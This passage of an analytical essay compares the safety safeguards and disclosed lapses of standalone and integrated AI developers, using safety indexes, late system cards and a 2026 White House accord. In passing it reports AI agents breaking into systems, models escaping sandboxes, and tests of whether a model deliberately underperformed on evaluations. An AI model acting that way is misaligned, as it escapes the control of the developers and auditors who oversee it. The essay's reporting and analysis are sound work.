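The evidence stops too early to include the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which Anthropic had not yet discovered. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it is hard to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. It also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect that. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer might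 reasonably decline to endorse that call.

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. If one of four experts grading an area lowered a company's grade from B to D, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.08 (2 ÷ 4 ÷ 6). Three such changes would nearly eliminate OpenAI's lead over Google, and about eight would eliminate Anthropic's.

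### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator required.

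OpenAI got 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The average for the 16 companies was 16. The differences at the top are too small to mean much. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about seven per company. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

On the individual indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies that had red-teamed for every risk named in the commitments. But Wang and colleagues credited Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, with empowering its trust and safety teams. Their evidence covers the year in which OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team.

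Published documents are an imperfect guide to conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they did not generate either. The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower figure matches its company scores. The evidence is two years old, and xAI was not among the 16 companies it scored.

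### Scores by type of owner

OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47 in the Future of Life Institute's index, while Google, Meta and xAI average 1.33. The gap is more than a full letter grade and looks like strong evidence in favor of standalone developers.

The gap almost disappears when the other four companies in the index are included. Adding Mistral in France (0.33) and DeepSeek (0.47) and Z.ai (0.88) in China, which also aren't divisions of larger technology groups, lowers the standalone average to 1.32. Adding Alibaba Cloud (0.87), which belongs to a large group, brings the integrated average to 1.21. If xAI counts as standalone, as it arguably was in 2025, integrated developers average higher than standalone ones, at 1.40 compared with 1.21.

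These averages are crude, partly because Chinese companies face more government rules and make fewer voluntary promises. But the scores from the White House study follow a similar pattern. Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI were all standalone developers, and each scored 13 points or fewer, well below Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic do better than most integrated developers, but so far they are exceptions among standalone ones.

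### The five safeguards compared

| Safeguard | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, but unclear who can stop a release | Yes, but the board has no power over releases | Yes, but no defined decision-maker |
| Timely system cards | Usually, with exceptions at OpenAI | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Very brief for Llama 4 | Late for Grok 4 |
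| Outside testing | Yes, more extensive at OpenAI | Yes, but no formal audit | Increasing | Little evidence |
| Published whistleblower policy | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Disclosure of agents' break-ins | Yes, in 2026 | No comparable review known | No comparable review known | No comparable review known |

Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks, as METR's list records, but there is less comparative evidence about whether they follow them.

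The biggest difference is in whistleblower policies. Of the nine companies in the index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one. Google and Meta had described theirs in the institute's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and found that OpenAI's and Google's treatment of staff had also fallen short of their policies.

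The safety frameworks have similar weaknesses whoever owns the company. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google could stop a release that senior management wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Commercial pressure on standalone companies is probably not the only cause, since Google and Meta did this too.

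Outside testing is limited at every company. OpenAI and Google pay some of their external testers, which makes those testers less independent. One expert on the panel said Anthropic had no independent audit and a "minimal external footprint". None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the main model the index examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which addresses the question behind many capability thresholds more directly than testing the model alone.

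### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, which is Google's term for a system card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card appeared 22 days later, on April 16, and did not mention external testing. On April 28, Google added that outside testers had taken part, but it did not name them.

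The card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its information about safety tests "meager", Fortune reported. Google said any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report, which appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. Google replied that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it told Time magazine that it gave the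 institute the model only after releasing it publicly.

Google can argue that it kept its promise to report, because the promise set no deadline. Its silence about government testing is harder to defend, because it had promised to disclose any government involvement in testing and for months would not say whether there had been any.

### Lapses at Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Nolan reported that Meta's card for Llama 4, its main model of 2025, was about as short as Google's. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. OpenAI later made a similar argument for its own reorganisations, so standalone companies are not the only ones to have lost separate safety teams.

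Microsoft's best-known lapse involved an OpenAI model. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them. Because Microsoft had its own product and users, it could bypass the board, so a standalone developer has to rely on its partners' discipline as well as its own.

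xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. In the 2026 index, one expert found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI had a framework, but no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. It also declined to answer the institute's survey for the first time.

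Several of the harms that the experts considered in 2026 affected ordinary users. The experts criticised xAI over reports that Grok had generated large amounts of child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to make fake nude images of others, including minors. They also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Families have sued companies of both kinds, OpenAI and Google, over deaths that they allege chatbots contributed to, but these are allegations, not findings.

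### Why a count of known lapses misleads

Suppose one company has 10 lapses in a year and 60% of them become public, while another has 20 and 20% become public. The public sees six lapses at the first company and four at the second, so the second looks safer even though it had twice as many.

The true number of lapses is the known number divided by the share that becomes public, so six known lapses at a 60% share means 10 in total, and four at 20% means 20. But nobody knows that share for any real company. If it is between 10% and 50% for a company with four known lapses, the total could be from 8 to 40.

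The number of known break-ins by Anthropic's agents rose from none to four within weeks in the summer of 2026, only because the company had finally looked for them. Microsoft's test in India became public because of a former employee of OpenAI, where staff were already arguing openly about safety.

The experts who graded the index had the same difficulty with companies about which little is known. No one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some experts noted this in the companies' favour, while others thought there was little to evaluate.

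Two separate searches would give a better estimate. Suppose journalists find six lapses at a company, an auditor finds five, and three are on both lists. The journalists found 60% of the auditor's lapses (3 ÷ 5). If they also found 60% of all the lapses, the total is about 10 (6 ÷ 0.6), two more than the eight known. This works only if the searches are independent. An auditor who starts from newspaper reports will find mostly the same lapses, and the estimate will be too low.

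Even an accurate count of lapses would give a late system card the same weight as an attack on another company. A useful comparison also has to include how much harm each lapse did or could have done.

### Differences other than ownership

Several other things could explain why some developers score better or have more known lapses:

- **Founders' beliefs.** The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought from the start that AI could be very dangerous. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks, according to the index, and Mistral came last.
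- **Staff activism.** Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and staff at Google DeepMind have objected to military contracts. Active staff may prevent some lapses, but they also make others public.
- **Press attention.** Journalists have followed OpenAI closely since the success of ChatGPT, so a dispute there is more likely to become news than one inside a large cloud business.
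- **Capability lead.** A weaker model may be unable to escape from a badly built sandbox. Its developer can be just as careless as OpenAI was and have no incident to report.
- **Size.** A large group has more products and users through which something can go wrong, but it also has more security staff and lawyers.

With only seven companies and at least five such differences between them, statistics cannot isolate the effect of ownership. A company that changed owners would be a better test, because much else about it would stay the same. xAI joined SpaceX between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, and its grade fell from D to F. But Elon Musk controlled xAI before and after the change, and with only one case, the drop could easily have other causes.

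### The case for an integrated developer

A company with other income can more easily delay a release. Google, for example, could postpone its next model by a year and still pay its researchers from advertising revenue. A large company also has more to lose, because an AI disaster could drive customers away from its email, search and cloud services too. It also has security departments with long experience of defending systems that billions of people use.

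Google's handling of Gemini 4 Argon supports this argument. On September 30, 2026, it released the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Google had strong reasons to hurry after a long gap without a new top model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described Argon as the company's most powerful model.

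Google's safety reporting had also improved. On October 13, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 30 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has separate sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly in them.

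However, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way in April 2026, five months earlier and without a parent company to pay for it. Google was already wealthy in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

Having other businesses to protect can also give a company more reason to keep a failure quiet. The penalties are not always large enough to matter. The $375 million finding against Meta, for example, is less than the company's average daily revenue.

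### The case for a standalone developer

A standalone company can write safety into its charter and give an outside body power over its board. A lab owned by a larger company can make its own promises, but the parent company's directors answer to shareholders who mostly invested in its other businesses. The index's governance grades fit this argument. Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C, while Google got a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

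The experts also found a gap between the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the political conduct of its parent company, Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis may be sincere, but he does not control the group's lobbying. Anthropic's chief executive has no parent company whose lobbying could contradict him. The experts criticised OpenAI for a similar gap between its words and its lobbying, though, so the problem can also arise at a company without a parent.

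People who join a company for its safety mission are also more likely to object when the company falls short of it. Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon both gave up senior or well-paid jobs and publicly explained why. A safety researcher at a large cloud company may care just as much but be one of very few among a hundred thousand colleagues. However, people who join for the mission may also side with the company's leaders, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

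### Outside rules that cover both kinds of company

Some safeguards no longer depend entirely on each company's own promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (as part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, and is President Trump's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

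Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord was one page long and had no penalties or timetable. The heads of the companies agreed to it over lunch at the White House. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were there, but their companies did not sign.

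The dates came on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

- By December 31, 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

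The controls are meant to check that models do not get into digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a direct response to the kind of incident OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026.

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A company could keep the first promise by signing a contract on December 31 and giving the auditor little to examine. It would also choose and pay the auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, but financial auditors follow detailed public standards and can face legal action if they fail.

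OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees on safety, so the accord may not require them to change much. It could matter more for xAI, where the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and for Meta, whose framework gives its board no power over releases. The accord could also make comparisons fairer, because differences in press attention and staff activism would matter much less if the auditors searched all six companies' records in the same way and published their findings.

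Some obligations are legally binding. The Future of Life Institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or soon will be. The Illinois law includes independent audits. The European Union also has rules for general-purpose models. These laws apply based on what a company develops, whether or not it has a parent, so Microsoft and Amazon cannot avoid them by declining to sign an accord.
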